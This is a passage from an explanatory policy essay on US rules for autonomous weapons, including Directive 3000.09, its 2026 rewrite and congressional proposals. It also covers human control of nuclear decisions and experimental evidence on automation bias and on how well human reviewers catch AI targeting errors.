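Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for unexpected behaviour. The directive's definition of "failure" is unusually broad, including decoys, faulty interaction between people and machines, and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as well as broken parts. After the *John McCain* collision, the Navy at first cleared the ship's system because its software had met its requirements. Under the directive's definition, the Pentagon could not clear a weapon for that reason alone.

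The tests are meant to make "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, acceptably rare. This definition is unclear about mistaken identity. The Patriot crew intended to hit the track on their screen, and the planners of the strike on Minab apparently intended to hit the building. The sensible reading is that both attacks count as unintended because nobody meant to hit a Tornado or a school, but the directive does not state this.

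Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military uses them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They do not have to consider whether the weapon might provoke an enemy or set off an enemy's automated defences.

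The review has large exemptions. It does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes probably fall under the second exemption. That exemption has a good reason, since waiting for approval is deadliest in these situations, but they are also the situations in which crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft.

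The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria in seven years, or the Pentagon had waived it for those that did.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on orders rather than hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are classed as semi-autonomous only because doctrine calls for using them that way. The Pentagon's directive forbids commanders to go beyond the approved use without a new approval, but in a war, orders are easier to change than hardware.

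The directive does not apply to cyber operations, so it would not cover an automatic counter-strike like the one on the hospital server. It also does not cover systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out software that only proposes targets, such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software, from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would bring much of the work that went wrong at Minab under the directive and greatly increase the number of systems to test.

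### Did the directive change in 2025 or 2026?

Congress changed the rules around the directive before anyone rewrote the directive itself. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes an enacted provision on notifying Congress of waivers.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the order implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints. The order did not amend the directive. But if suppliers can no longer set their own limits, the remaining limits come from the law and the Pentagon's policies, so the directive matters more. Because the directive is a policy and not a law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking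 Congress.

President Trump ordered a rewrite on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and requires annual reviews after that. No new version seems to have been published by early December, although the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability much as Leveson does, as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so a weapon can meet this definition and still be unsafe. Controllability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system, is more useful here, but it depends on somebody noticing that a correction is needed.

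Opinions differ on how much will change. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies and co-wrote the study of automated nuclear threats, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum makes the chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, pressed Hegseth about the short deadline in a letter, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego (2026) asked what would protect American and allied troops if the revised policy shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment.

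The Pentagon's plans for drones will put pressure on the rules, whatever the new version contains. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced a command that would combine buying drones with using them, so that troops and engineers could "rapidly iterate". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

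Under the 2023 directive, a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets requires a new senior review before development and another before use. Suppose the command has 20 weapons that need these reviews and substantially changes each one every two months. At two reviews per change, officials who had reportedly done none by 2019 would face 240 a year, or about one every working day. They would have to delegate the work, rush it, or decide that few changes are substantial. But rapid changes can also fix dangerous faults sooner, and the directive requires weapons that engineers can quickly reprogram. The difficulty is making the reviews as fast as the changes without making them superficial.

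Congress may take some of these choices away from the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would turn the review into law. As Liang describes it, weapons would have to let operators intervene and record how they selected targets. Incidents, including near misses, would be collected centrally. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon much more discretion. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) see important gaps in the Senate's efforts to protect civilians. Funding is also a problem, because the Senate draft would give the Pentagon's operational testing office more work, while the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

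### Human control of nuclear weapons

The promises about nuclear weapons are firmer on who makes the decision, but few are binding:

| Commitment | Legal force | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Law, but only a statement of policy | Human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision | The analysis on which the president relies |
| Biden and Xi's statement, November 2024 | Political promise | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning systems, and any way to check |
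| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Not binding | AI in nuclear command and communications | Any means of enforcement |
| Senate draft defence act for fiscal 2027 | Binding only if enacted | A ban on AI deciding to launch or detonate a weapon | Targeting |

The 2025 act also states that AI should not compromise the checks that prove an order is genuine. The statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping after a meeting in Peru was brief, but it was the first time the two countries' leaders had publicly agreed on the point. The United Nations resolution is broader because it covers both the decision and the systems around it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed a separate ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the Senate committee left the ban out of its draft.

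A leader could keep all these promises and still launch because of a machine's mistake. Suppose that software combines all the satellite and radar data and shows the president a 97 percent certainty of an attack. The president then gives the order, and officers carry it out by hand. No AI has decided anything, but the president has had little else to go on, whereas Petrov could call the radar stations himself.

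The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review came closest to addressing this by promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise to the information the president receives. But the promise is only a policy, and a person who passes on a machine's summary without reading it would still count as being in the loop. A stronger promise would also guarantee that leaders receive the separate sensor reports.

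### How often people accept a wrong answer

All these rules assume that a person who can stop a mistake will often do so. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use advice from a machine. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system and others from a human analyst, with varying descriptions of how good the adviser was. Participants could then change their answers.

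In one experiment, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how the adviser was described. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make some operators more trusting, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. The participants were members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

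Other experiments give a better idea of how large the effect can be. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Students with an automated aid missed about 41 percent of the events that the aid failed to report, while students without one missed about 3 percent of them. When the aid recommended something that the other instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

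Experience makes people less likely to accept an automated system's errors, but even experts often accept them. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists were doing their normal kind of work and could check each rating against the scan. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the rating was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent.

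Published evidence of this kind is much scarcer for soldiers and intelligence analysts. Hawley's work on Patriot crews suggests the same conclusion, but it draws mainly on accidents and field tests, where researchers cannot hold everything else constant. Trained crews may be more careful than students because they know people can die, but they also work under more pressure.

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. If a machine makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of them.

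A more accurate machine can still make the system safer, even if reviewers become less alert and miss a larger share of its mistakes. If a machine is wrong about 10 percent of targets and reviewers miss 16 percent of its mistakes, 16 wrong targets in every 1,000 get through. If the machine is wrong about 1 percent and reviewers miss 30 percent of its mistakes, only three get through. That is about a fivefold reduction, and it would be tenfold if reviewers had stayed as alert as before.

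### Delay, a first guess and other remedies

Designers have tried to make people think before they accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a pictured meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often under these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed some. They disliked the most effective designs the most.

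Deciding before getting a machine's advice protected people much less in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, identified a target as an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell sharply.

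The difference may come from what people could check. Participants in the meal experiment could look at the picture again, but those in the simulated strike had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's confident answers. If so, judging first helps mainly when people can still go back to the evidence. The same applies to delay. An extra minute could have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, who had the airliner's altitude on a console, but not an analyst in the Minab case who had only the old database record.

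Adding a second reviewer may not help. Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that crews of two were as likely as individuals to miss events the automated aid had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. In related work, people made fewer errors when they knew they would answer for the accuracy of their decisions. This partly supports the White House's emphasis on accountable commanders, provided commanders answer for accuracy and not only for speed.

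Armed forces could also measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Airport security services already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how often they miss one. A targeting staff could do the same with false targets, as long as the software removes each one before it can reach a weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires proof that training and displays allow people to exercise judgment, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A commander who knew reviewers caught only four in ten planted errors would have a good reason to slow down.

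### When is human approval worth having?

People who consider approval essential have a strong argument about rare disasters. Even a poor reviewer prevents some mistakes. A person can use knowledge that nobody wrote into the rule, as Petrov did, and can refuse to act on an answer that makes no sense. Officials also stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship after looking at the original intelligence.

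Sceptics reply that machines are often better than their reviewers. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. As military AI improves, a larger share of human corrections could therefore be mistakes.

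Accuracy can mislead, however, because it counts all errors equally. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. Reviewers catch ten of those but also reject 49 of the 980 correct targets. Accuracy falls from 98 percent to about 94 percent, but strikes on the wrong building fall by half. For a planned bombing campaign, that is a good trade, since planners can look at the 49 again the next day. For a ship under missile attack, it would be a terrible one, because each wrongly rejected target is an incoming missile.

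Automation that acts without approval can be safer when the danger is unmistakable and the action does little harm. American F-16s have a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, often because the pilot has passed out. It has saved more than ten pilots, and waiting for approval would defeat its purpose. Automation can also prevent human mistakes while leaving the decision to a person. For example, after the *Vincennes* disaster, Admiral Crowe recommended adding an "ascending" or "descending" label. The evidence that good automation reduces human error is much stronger for these uses than for choosing whom to attack.

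The most serious objection to human approval is that it makes people comfortable with systems they would otherwise distrust. Suppose targeting software picks the wrong target 2 percent of the time. If nobody reviewed its choices, commanders would use it for only 100 strikes and hit about two wrong targets. If a review step persuades them to use it for 1,000 strikes, the software will make about 20 errors, and reviewers who catch half of them will still let through about ten. They would have to catch nine errors in ten to keep the number at two. Requiring someone to sign off on every strike may also protect the people who set the pace, because the blame for a disaster falls on whoever signed.

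Speed makes errors harder for reviewers to catch. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If 20 reviewers share 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, each target gets less than ten minutes, even if nobody takes a break. That is enough time to read and approve a summary, but rarely enough to find out what a building is used for.

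On this evidence, requiring human approval is better than not requiring it for planned strikes and anything irreversible. But the requirement is weak unless the reviewer has a separate source of information, time to use it and permission to say no. Directive 3000.09 covers the operator's controls and training reasonably well, but it does not require a second source of information or limit how many decisions one person may approve in an hour.
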